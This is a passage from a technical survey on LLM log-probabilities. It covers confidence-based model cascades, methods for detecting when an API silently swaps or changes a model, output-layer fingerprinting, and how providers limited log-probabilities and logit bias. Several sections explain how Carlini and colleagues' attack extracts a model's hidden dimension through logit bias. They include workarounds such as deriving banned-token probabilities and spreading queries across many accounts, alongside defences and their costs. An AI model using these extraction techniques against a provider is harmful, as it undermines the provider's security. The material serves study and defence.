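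*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) criticizes earlier work on cascades for not measuring how well the question text alone predicts difficulty. Without that baseline, a study may credit log-probabilities with information that a simple router could have found in the question.

A system can also combine a difficulty estimate with token confidence. *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (2026) estimates how hard an action on a computer screen will be, then requires a higher confidence score for harder actions. The score is $(\bar\ell + 3)/3$, where $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability of the small model's output. An average of −0.3 gives a score of 0.90, which is above the threshold of 0.80 for easy actions but below the 0.92 required for hard ones.

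### Repeated answers and separate verifiers

If the cheap model returns only text, the cascade can sample several answers to each query and forward the query to the more expensive model when the answers disagree. With $k$ answers per query, the cost becomes $k\,c_1 + r\,c_2$. Sampling five answers raises the total in the first example from 7 to 11.

Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, used one answer from each of three small models instead. Their cascade returned the answer most similar to the others, or called Llama 3.1-70B if none was similar enough. The table compares it with the best cascade based on token confidence, giving both 40% of the computation that the 70B model used:

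| Task | Agreement | Token confidence | 70B model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given passage (SQuAD) | 84.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 75.0% | 77.6% | 80.7% |

Agreement has the added advantage that it can select the best of three answers as well as choose which queries to pass on. It did worse on trivia, where answers are short and the models have to rely on memory.

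A separate verifier can also judge the answer's text. FrugalGPT, an early cascade system, trained a model to score each answer from the query and the answer. AutoMix has the small model check its own work. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) cites savings of up to 98% for FrugalGPT and over 50% for AutoMix, but these figures depend heavily on the models' prices and on how many queries are easy.

Bouchard's experiments allow a closer comparison, because they include scores trained on the text of the query and answer. One learned to predict whether the current model was right, and the other whether the next model would do better. The table shows how many percentage points a two-model cascade gained over the best single model at the same budget:

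| Benchmark | Token entropy, no training | Text score, trained on correctness | Text score, trained on benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA | 5.7 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| MATH | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

An untrained score calculated from top-k lists beat the text score trained on correctness on all five benchmarks. The text score trained on benefit beat token entropy on three of them. Log-probabilities are therefore most useful to a developer who has few labelled examples or expects the queries to change. With many labelled answers from both models, a score that uses only text can do as well or better.

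Asking a small model how confident it is works less well than using its log-probabilities. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of estimating confidence on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Stated confidence was consistently poor, while average log-probability was among the three best methods, along with two that read the model's internal activations.

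### Which model has to return log-probabilities

Only the first model in a two-model cascade has to return log-probabilities, because the strong model's answer goes straight to the user. Nguyen ran the small models on a laptop and called Claude through a commercial service, using only its text. A provider's best model can therefore still be used as the second model in a cascade when the provider withholds its log-probabilities.

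A confidence-based cascade can include proprietary models unless its first model is proprietary and returns no log-probabilities. A developer can instead start with an open-weight model, either running it themselves or renting it from a host that returns log-probabilities. Soiffer and colleagues therefore overstate the restriction when they argue that the need for internal access rules out confidence-based cascades with proprietary models.

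The access needed also depends on the confidence score. The sum, average and quantiles use only the log-probabilities of the tokens the model generated. The gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens requires a top-2 list, and entropy requires a longer one. Bouchard asked for the top 15 tokens, but the company hosting the Llama models returned only five.

Some designs need more from the large model than generated text. Gupta and colleagues improved their learned rule by adding a vector from the large model's first decoder layer, which a text-only API does not provide. In Google Research's *Speculative cascades*, the large model checks the small model's draft in parallel instead of starting again. It must therefore be able to score supplied text, as with prompt log-probabilities.

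### Confident mistakes and changed models

A cascade cannot correct a wrong answer that the smaller model gives with high confidence. Hossen and colleagues tested their three pairs of models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. When the smaller Qwen3 model classified texts by topic, passing half of them to the larger model raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.2%, close to the larger model's own 84.3%. On a multilingual set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, choosing which half to pass on by confidence worked no better than choosing at random for two of the three pairs. Even among the fifth of answers in which the small models were most confident, 63% to 86% were wrong.

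A single threshold can also affect users differently. In one of these tests, the share of queries passed on differed by 30 percentage points between languages. Using a separate threshold for each language removed the gap and usually had little effect on overall accuracy.

Written reasoning can also mask a model's uncertainty. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) looked at school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong. The longer the model reasoned, the more confident it became in its wrong answer, until the cascade no longer passed the problem to the stronger model. Stopping the reasoning earlier kept its confidence low enough for the cascade to pass the problem on.

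A threshold can stop working if the provider updates the cheap model without notice. Chuang and colleagues found that the distribution of scores depends more on the model and the scoring method than on the questions, so a threshold is easier to reuse for new questions but must be reset for a new model. Suppose an update makes the model more confident but no more accurate, and $r$ falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The average cost drops from 7 to 3, which looks like an improvement, but more mistakes reach users. An update that makes the model less confident could raise $r$ to 0.6 and the cost to 13.

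A sudden change in $r$ is a useful warning that the cheap model may have changed, but it can also mean that users have started asking different questions. To find out which, the developer can run the original labelled queries again. If the cheap model is a downloaded open-weight model, it changes only when the developer changes it. The strong model may still change, and if it gets worse at the task, the old threshold will send it queries that the cheap model would have answered better.

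## Checking which model an API is serving

Rerunning labelled queries can show that a model has become worse at one task, but doing so every hour is too expensive. Many callers also just want to know whether the provider is still running the same model. A provider can update a model, store its weights less precisely to save money (quantization) or replace it with a cheaper one without changing the name callers use. Software may then stop working, and researchers may be unable to reproduce their results.

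Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, yet took weeks to detect.

Comparing a saved top-k list for a fixed prompt with a new list the next day doesn't show whether the model has changed, because the log-probabilities usually differ even when the provider has changed nothing.

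### Why identical requests return different numbers

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software divides up long sums, which can change how the results are rounded. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes varying batch sizes as the largest source of differences between runs. The caller cannot control how many other people are using the server, and setting the temperature to zero does not remove the rounding differences.

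*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on four open models by running the same questions alongside different sets of other questions. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. The softmax helps explain this. If rounding raises one token's logit by a small amount $\delta$, its probability $p$ rises by about $p(1-p)\delta$, which is close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. But its log-probability rises by about $(1-p)\delta$, which does not shrink for unlikely tokens. The lower log-probabilities on a top-k list are therefore at least as noisy as the top one.

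### Log-probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) deals with the noise by comparing averages. The caller sends the prompt "x", asks for one token of output and records the top-k list. The caller repeats this to collect ten lists as a baseline, then compares them with ten later lists. If a token is missing from a list, the caller assigns it the lowest log-probability on that list, since the missing token cannot be more likely than that.

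The caller then averages each token's log-probability before and after. If these averages are $a_i$ and $b_i$ for token $i$, and $m$ tokens appear in total, the test statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i |a_i - b_i|$$

Here is an example with two tokens and only three requests on each side:

| Token | Before | After | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | −0.44, −0.45, −0.46 | −0.48, −0.49, −0.50 | 0.04 |
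| cold | −1.44, −1.45, −1.46 | −1.36, −1.37, −1.38 | 0.08 |

$S$ is the average difference, 0.06. To check whether noise alone could produce this value, the caller runs a permutation test, which pools all six lists, splits them into two random groups of three, and recalculates $S$ for each split. If the model hasn't changed, the real split should look like any other. The p-value is the share of splits with an $S$ at least as large as the real one. Six lists can be split in 20 ways, and only the real split and its mirror image reach 0.06, so the p-value is 0.10, which is weak evidence that the model changed. With ten lists on each side, there are 184,756 splits, and the p-value can be as low as 0.00001.

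To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open models with up to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each by fine-tuning them, adding random noise to their weights or setting some weights to zero. The AUC in the table is the AUROC for telling changed models from unchanged ones:

| Method | What it compares | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
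|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Top-k lists for one token | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions from MMLU | Accuracy on 100 questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra questions is its lower cost. The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and one response to each prompt per hour. A test needs ten new responses, so running an entirely new test every hour would cost ten times as much, or about $1.40 a year for tracking and more than $3,000 for the algebra questions.

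Tracking was also better at detecting some very small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers removed about one weight in a thousand. To reach the same AUC, the algebra questions needed one in sixteen weights to be removed, and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

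### What monitoring found on live services

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by one of ten providers, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three were in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same.

To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and far outside its usual range for that endpoint. An $S$ of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of 2.7, so the count leaves out the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

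New weights, a different system prompt and new server software can all produce a high $S$, so the caller can't tell from $S$ what caused a change. On one endpoint, the listed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converted tokens to text. The caller also can't tell from $S$ whether the answers have become worse.

A test that compares an endpoint only with its own past results will miss any substitution made before the first measurement. It can also miss changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner. A dishonest provider could recognize the one-letter prompt and send it to the original model. The test also can't be used on the many endpoints that return no log-probabilities.

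### Identifying a model by the shape of its outputs

A caller who has more of the distribution can test whether a particular model produced it, because a model's output layer confines its logits to a space with few dimensions. In the earlier four-token model, the centred lists all have the form $(x+y,\; x-y,\; -x+y,\; -x-y)$, so the values for "hot" and "good" always add up to zero. The list (2, 1, 0, −3) breaks this rule, so it must come from another model.

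This linear signature is easy to copy. Anyone who has worked out a model's output space through its API can pick any $x$ and $y$ and get a list that passes the test. For example, $x = 5$ and $y = 1$ give (6, 4, −4, −6), which passes even if the model would never produce it.

The ellipse that normalization creates is much harder to copy. Suppose normalization gives every hidden vector in the toy model a length of 1, so that $x^2 + y^2 = 1$. A list with $x = 0.6$ and $y = 0.8$ still passes, but the forged list does not. In a real model, the ellipse has thousands of dimensions, and a forger has to know its exact shape.

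Finlayson and colleagues know of no way to produce new points on the ellipse without first fitting it to existing outputs. The queries alone would cost more than $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices.

Someone who knows a model's ellipse can easily check an output against it by reversing the last steps of the model's calculation and seeing whether the resulting vector has the right length. Finlayson and colleagues tried this on outputs from four open models, after adjusting each output to match the other models' linear signatures. Outputs were always several orders of magnitude closer to the true source's ellipse than to the other models' ellipses. The method even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

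They propose using the ellipse as proof of origin. Suppose the law required providers to give their ellipses to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the answer's log-probabilities against the provider's ellipse without needing the prompt or most of the model's weights.

The proposal has several weaknesses:

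- The ellipse works like a shared password, so the third party could forge outputs too. For an open-weight model, anyone could.
- Each check covers only one position. A user could collect genuine distributions from different answers and arrange them into a text that the model never wrote. Finlayson and colleagues suggest using a prompt inverter to detect this, because each distribution contains information about the text before it.
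- The verifier needs at least as many log-probabilities as the model has hidden dimensions. A top-20 list can sometimes rule a model out, but it cannot confirm that the model produced the output.

### Tests that need only text

If a model returns no log-probabilities, callers have to check it using only its answers. Rounding noise makes log-probabilities harder to compare, but it helps with this check. At temperature zero, a model normally starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time, but for a few prompts two tokens are so nearly tied that noise decides between them. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing.

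Chauvin and colleagues (2026) find such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those whose answers differ. With five of these prompts, they reached an AUC of 0.90 on an expanded version of TinyChange, slightly below log-probability tracking. Running a complete test every hour would cost about $2.20 a year, compared with $1.40 for tracking. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 and reached 0.88.

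They found nearly tied prompts for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, which hosts open models, confirms one of these changes. In January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

Other text tests are meant to identify the model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for things like a random number or a favourite colour, in four languages. Different models strongly favour different answers. With a threshold that made false alarms and missed substitutions equally common, each error rate was 7.3%, or 10.6% with about 120 requests per check.

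*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Forty answers were enough to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. Parikh then checked 96 endpoints of open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One of the others, sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, answered like Google's Gemma 4. It also charged for exactly the number of input tokens that Gemma 4 would use, which is strong evidence because the two models split text differently. The provider said it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Another mismatch probably came from a reasoning model running with its reasoning turned off, and Parikh could not resolve the remaining two.

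A very sensitive test can reject an honest provider. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that takes 250 requests and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for each of four models. It nearly always detected a substitute, but it also often rejected the correct model when the settings had changed. It rejected GPT-6 Sol every time the researchers made large changes to the model's instructions. *KBF* (2026) is less sensitive. It compares which obscure facts a model gets right, and quantized versions still pass, so detecting quantization requires a finer test.

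Results can also change within weeks. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared answers from 20 relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models, with answers from the official APIs for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave significantly different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, the result changed for 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model, so a single check is not enough to judge a relay.

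These tests are reliable only if the provider treats test questions like any others. A provider that recognizes the test questions can send them to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) contrasts tests of this kind with TOPLOC, a system in which the provider publishes a compact record of the model's internal activations for others to check. TOPLOC gives much stronger guarantees, but only if the provider takes part.

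## How providers have limited log-probabilities and logit bias

Tracking a model through its log-probabilities works only as long as the provider returns them. OpenAI has changed what its APIs return several times since 2023, and each restriction has ended some uses of log-probabilities but not others.

### Early completion models and the echo setting

OpenAI's original text interface, the completions API, continues a given piece of text. At each position in the continuation, it could return up to five likely tokens with their log-probabilities. Willison (2023), in *LLM 0.11*, called this the most interesting feature of completion models when OpenAI released a new completion model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, in September 2023.

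Callers could also turn on a setting called echo, which repeated the prompt at the start of the answer. Carlini and colleagues explain that if callers also asked for log-probabilities, the API returned them for the prompt's tokens too. Callers could therefore score a whole document with a single request.

In 2023, OpenAI stopped accepting the two settings together, although callers could still use either one alone. It applied the restriction to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in October, within weeks of the model's release. After that, callers could score a prompt only with base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. Some customers learned of the change by email and complained about the short notice. OpenAI's *Changelog*, which goes back to October 2023, doesn't mention the change. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists September 28, 2026, as the shutdown date for the last two base models,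 babbage-002 and davinci-002.

Without echo, some benchmarks required many more requests. Suppose a question has four possible endings of ten tokens each, and the ending with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. With echo, scoring the question took four requests. Without it, the caller needs one request for the first token of all four endings and nine more for each ending, or 37 in total. For 10,000 questions, the total rises from 40,000 requests to 370,000, and some of the tokens will still be missing from the top-5 lists. Benchmarks with single-letter answers were affected much less, because the letters usually appear on the list for the first generated token.

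Without prompt log-probabilities, auditors lost a way to test whether a model had trained on a particular text. Models tend to give text from their training data a higher probability than similar text they have not seen. An auditor might find that the tokens of a book passage have an average log-probability of −0.9, and those of a paraphrase −2.1. Researchers usually convert this average to perplexity by reversing its sign and raising $e$ to that power, which gives 2.5 for the passage and 8.2 for the paraphrase. A gap like this suggests that the model has seen the passage, though the original may simply be more natural English. An auditor can still give the model the start of the passage and see whether it continues word for word, but this detects only text that the model has memorized very well.

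The change also made it slightly harder to copy a model's output layer. With echo, one long prompt produced a separate list at every position. Carlini and colleagues got a similar effect by using logit bias to make the model repeat one token. An ordinary request to gpt-3.5-turbo used nine tokens, seven of them overhead, and revealed four logits, or 2.25 tokens per logit. A request that makes the model repeat a token 100 times uses 108 tokens and reveals 400 logits, or 0.27 tokens per logit.

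### Log-probabilities return in the chat API

In July 2023, OpenAI labelled the completions API "legacy" and said it would concentrate on its chat API, which takes a list of messages instead of a piece of text. It also announced that older completion models, including ada, babbage and davinci, would shut down on January 4, 2024. At the time, the chat API returned no log-probabilities. In the forum thread *Logprobs in ChatCompletion?*, a developer whose software relied on top-5 lists from a fine-tuned completion model complained that the work was now useless.

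OpenAI promised the feature at its developer conference in November 2023. A user in another thread, *Accessing logprob from API*, tried it too early and got an error because the API did not recognize the setting. According to the changelog, OpenAI added log-probabilities to the chat API on December 15. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. It added log-probabilities to the stable version of its API dated June 1, 2024, according to *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*.

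The chat API returns log-probabilities only for generated tokens, so it did not restore the scoring of supplied text. Carlini and colleagues worked with lists of five tokens, but OpenAI now allows up to 20. If logit bias still affected the lists, reading a full distribution over 100,000 tokens would now take about 5,300 requests instead of 25,000.

### What OpenAI and Google changed in 2024

Before publishing their attack, Carlini and colleagues disclosed it to every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also disclosed it to several services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant worked there. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response.

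OpenAI kept both features but stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities. For the soup prompt with a bias of +4 on "good", the change looks like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model writes "good" | 64% | 64% |
| Top-2 list | good −0.445, hot −1.445 | hot −0.452, cold −1.452 |

A caller might try to get around this by forcing the model to write an unlikely token and then reading that token's log-probability. This doesn't work in the chat API, which reports −9999 for any generated token outside the 20 most likely.

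The change makes the attack more expensive but does not prevent it, because an attacker can still run the logit bias search using only the text output. Carlini and colleagues say that having both log-probabilities and logit bias makes their attack ten times cheaper, though the query rates they measured suggest nearly fifteen times. If the price rose in proportion, finding the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would have cost between $8,000 and $12,000 instead of $800.

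Much less is known about Google's response. Its API for PaLM 2, an earlier language model, was among those vulnerable to the attack. Carlini and colleagues write that Google adopted defences like the ones they suggest, which either prevent the attack or make it more expensive, but they do not name Google's defences in the main text of their paper. OpenAI's changelog also has no entry for the change OpenAI made.

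### What the defences cost honest users

**Removing logit bias** would stop every attack in the paper, since all of them need it. It would also stop developers from using logit bias to ban words, restrict answers to a few labels or imitate fine-tuning. For the last of these, a developer fine-tunes a small open model, measures how much each logit has changed and adds the differences to a large closed model as biases. If fine-tuning raised the logit of "cold" by 2 in the small model, the same bias would make "cold" the large model's most likely word in the soup example, at 69%.

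Other features can now replace some uses of logit bias. Since August 2024, OpenAI's API has let developers force answers into a specified format, which can include a list of permitted labels. This works even for labels of several tokens, which logit bias handles badly. But it can't make a word slightly more likely, so it doesn't help with imitating fine-tuning.

Removing logit bias might not be enough if callers can set any temperature. A token whose logit is 14 points below the most likely token's is about 1.2 million times less likely than that token at temperature 1, but only 1,100 times less likely at temperature 2 and 2.7 times less likely at temperature 14. A caller could therefore estimate the logit gap by counting how often each token appears at a high temperature, although this would take very many requests. OpenAI's chat API allows temperatures up to 2 for models that support the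 setting.

**A list of banned tokens.** This would preserve the most common use of logit bias. Carlini and colleagues write that it would still prevent their attack, but their own method for an API that accepts only a bias of −1 also works with a ban, which is just a much larger negative bias. If $y$ and $y'$ are the top token's log-probabilities before and after the ban, the banned token's original probability is

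$$p_i = 1 - e^{\,y - y'}$$

Banning "good" raises "hot" from 0.6364 to 0.6572, and the formula correctly gives 0.0317 for "good". A list of banned tokens is therefore safe only if the API calculates log-probabilities before applying the ban or doesn't return them. If the API returns only text, a caller can still learn the ranking by banning the most likely token, seeing which token replaces it, and repeating.

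**A provider can forbid using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request.** OpenAI had already forbidden combining echo with log-probabilities. This defence raises the cost of the attack by the same factor of about ten. It mainly hurts developers who want to restrict an answer to certain labels and also see each label's probability. They could request the log-probabilities without a bias and pick out the labels themselves, but only if all the labels are on the returned list.

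OpenAI's actual change is less restrictive because a request can still use both logit bias and log-probabilities. A developer can force the model to choose between two labels and see their original probabilities in the same response, as long as both labels are among the 20 most likely tokens.

**Adding noise.** Enough random noise in the logits would prevent the attack, but it would also make log-probabilities less accurate for everyone else. An error of 0.1 in a log-probability turns a probability of 0.50 into about 0.45 or 0.55, which could move an answer across a developer's confidence threshold. A small amount of noise would give little protection. The toy model with two hidden dimensions had singular values of 4.90, 2.00 and 0, and noise that raised the last one to 0.1 would still leave an obvious drop after the second. If the noise is different every time, a caller can also send the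 same request 100 times and average the results, which reduces the noise tenfold.

A provider could limit how many requests with a logit bias it accepts for any one prompt. If each request reveals five logits and the limit is 400 requests, the caller can read at most 2,000 logits per prompt, which is too few to distinguish a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 from one with 8,192.

Carlini and colleagues see several problems with this limit. It must not depend on the model's real hidden dimension, or it would reveal the number it is meant to protect. Because one person can open many accounts, the provider must also record all users' requests and count them together, and that record is a privacy risk. Unrelated users who sent the same common prompt would use up each other's allowance.

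**Detecting abuse.** Extraction takes many requests. Carlini and colleagues needed up to 2 million to find ada's hidden dimension and up to 40 million for each gpt-3.5-turbo model. One account sending 40 million short prompts with changing biases would be easy to notice, but an attacker could spread them across many accounts. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts, which would reduce the load to about 1,700 requests each. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attackers have often defeated similar detection systems in the past. A strict filter could also block honest auditors, because monitoring a model with the prompt "x" every hour produces similarly short, repetitive requests.

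A provider could change the model instead of the API by adding a second, nonlinear stage to the output layer. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this would add a matrix of more than 10 billion parameters, about 24 times as many as an ordinary output layer has with a hidden dimension of 4,096.

Providers could much more easily disguise the hidden dimension by adding weak, random directions to the output. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768, look as if it had 1,024. The additions are too small to affect the model's predictions much. However, a caller could still read full distributions to train a student model or recover a prompt.

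### What providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI still documents top-20 log-probabilities and logit biases from −100 to 100 for its chat API, but warns that support varies by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove all log-probability settings unless they have turned the model's reasoning off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide does not list logit bias among the settings to remove. It also does not cover GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November.

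For other providers, the broadest figures come from a 2025 survey by Chauvin and colleagues. They sent the prompt "x" to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter and got a proper answer from 710. When they repeated the request with log-probabilities turned on, 164 endpoints (23% of the 710) returned them.

The table combines OpenAI's 2026 documentation with the survey's results:

| Provider | Longest list | Logit bias | Year |
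|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reasoning turned off | 20 | −100 to 100, varies by model | 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | none | unclear | 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure | 5 | not tested | 2025 |
| xAI | 8 | not tested | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 20 | not tested | 2025 |
| Fireworks (host of open-weight models) | 5 | not tested | 2025 |
| Other hosts of open-weight models in the survey | 20 | not tested | 2025 |

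The 2025 rows may be out of date, and they show what callers received through OpenRouter, which may differ from what a provider offers directly. The table omits Google's Gemini API and Vertex AI, and the APIs of Anthropic, Alibaba and Mistral, because the survey gives no separate figures for them. None of these companies was among the ten providers that Chauvin and colleagues later monitored, but this is only weak evidence that their APIs returned no log-probabilities. Some hosts did return log-probabilities for open-weight models from these companies, including Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and several Mistral models.

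A model can also stop returning log-probabilities that its documentation seems to allow. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that requests to GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off had stopped working. A reply said that GPT-5.4 models returned the log-probability of the generated token but left the list of alternatives empty. The problem may not have affected everyone, since Montero-Porras and colleagues obtained top-5 lists from GPT-5.4 for their study of number choices.

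Other restrictions make log-probabilities more expensive without removing them. On September 24, 2025, Chauvin and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had begun to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models for calls made through OpenRouter, but not through OpenAI's own API. At the prices they used, this would raise the yearly cost of tracking a model every hour from $0.14 to about $1.70. That is still cheap, but a similar minimum would matter much more to someone who needed millions of one-token answers.

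OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which return log-probabilities, on January 14, 2027. It recommends switching to GPT-6 Luna, which, according to the guide, can still return log-probabilities with reasoning turned off. OpenAI has also deprecated the system fingerprint, a code in each response that identified the server's configuration and that callers could use to detect changes.

There is some sign that log-probabilities will remain part of the standard interface. In January 2026, OpenAI announced Open Responses, a shared specification meant to let software switch between providers more easily. Its *Reference Endpoints* (2026) includes a setting for how many likely tokens to return at each position, but the setting is optional and a given model may not support it.

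### Why two 2025 papers disagree about availability

In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI as "the only major commercial provider that allows access to logprobs". However, Chauvin and colleagues found log-probabilities on all of xAI's models available through OpenRouter. The difference in dates can't explain the discrepancy, because they were collecting log-probabilities from Grok 4 between July and October of that year.

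Chauvin and colleagues can detect a change in a model with a list of five tokens. To check an output against a model's ellipse, Finlayson and colleagues need at least as many log-probabilities as the model has hidden dimensions, which usually means thousands. No list in the survey was nearly that long, so a caller would also need logit bias to find the rest. Finlayson and colleagues add that even OpenAI allowed this for only a few models and through improvised workarounds, which suggests they were not describing an ordinary top-20 list.

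xAI did return log-probabilities, so their sentence is wrong as written. It may be right in the narrower sense that only OpenAI let callers work out the log-probability of any token they chose. Chauvin and colleagues didn't test whether xAI or the other providers accepted a logit bias, so the survey doesn't show whether this narrower claim is true.

The 23% figure can also mislead because it counts endpoints, and a popular open-weight model can have many of them, hosted by several companies. Of the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, 71 belonged to one host, Chutes, while OpenAI and xAI together had only 33. Developers therefore had plenty of choice among open-weight models but very little among leading closed ones.

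### Stated reasons and guesses

OpenAI has explained some of these changes. It said it was moving away from the completions API to focus on chat, and it described the completion models it planned to retire in 2026 as older models with declining usage. The reason for the 2024 change is also fairly clear, since Carlini and colleagues, who worked with OpenAI on the attack, report that the company acted in response.

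The reason for removing echo is less certain. Carlini and colleagues cite the removal as an example of a common security measure, forbidding a combination of features while allowing each one separately. One of them worked at OpenAI, which makes a security motive more plausible, but they do not present security as the company's reason. Customers suggested other motives at the time, without offering evidence. Some thought OpenAI wanted to stop people from checking whether its models had trained on copyrighted books. Others suspected that it wanted to prevent teachers from using the scores to detect AI-written essays, or users from noticing when a model got worse.

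OpenAI's September 3, 2026 changelog entry for GPT-6 Astra gives no reason for the missing log-probabilities either. It lists them with temperature and top-p, another sampling control, as settings developers need to remove from their code.

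## Why reasoning models return few or no log-probabilities

GPT-6 Astra keeps the restriction on log-probabilities that OpenAI introduced with its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes a trace of intermediate steps before its answer, and OpenAI hides the trace from the caller. Because of the restriction, some developers have lost the confidence score they relied on. But a log-probability read after a trace would be a poor replacement, because it covers only the last step of the model's work.

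### OpenAI's models since 2024

OpenAI's original guide to these models, which survives as *Reasoning models*, a copy on another site, lists log-probabilities as unsupported during the beta phase. OpenAI also fixed temperature and top-p at 1 and both penalties for repetition at 0, and promised to add some of the missing settings later.

Logit bias was a partial exception. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI o1 streaming now available + API access for tiers 1–5* reported that it still worked on o1 models, but that a positive bias could keep the model reasoning forever. This is probably because the bias also applied to the hidden trace, where the model kept choosing the favoured token instead of the one that ends the reasoning. Developers who restrict an answer to a few labels usually cap it at one token, but that doesn't help here because OpenAI counts reasoning tokens towards the limit, so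 the model would reach it before it began to answer.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, asking it for log-probabilities produced an error. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the message as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Reasoning may not be the whole explanation, because another user, in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, reports that gpt-5-chat, a variant that does not reason, didn't return them either.

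GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 brought log-probabilities back for callers who set the reasoning effort to "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives this as the default for GPT-5.2, so a developer who left the setting alone could get them. Any higher effort raised an error. The table shows what OpenAI has documented:

| Model | Released | With reasoning | With reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | not supported | cannot turn off |
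| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | error | not available |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | late 2025 | error | supported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | not supported | cannot turn off |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | not supported | supported |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | not supported | cannot turn off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 2026 | not supported | supported |

GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol and dropped the option to turn reasoning off. OpenAI describes it as performing nearly as well as Astra, so among the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, only the less capable ones can return log-probabilities. OpenAI's November 17 changelog entry for GPT-6.2 does not mention log-probabilities.

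### What users received with reasoning turned off

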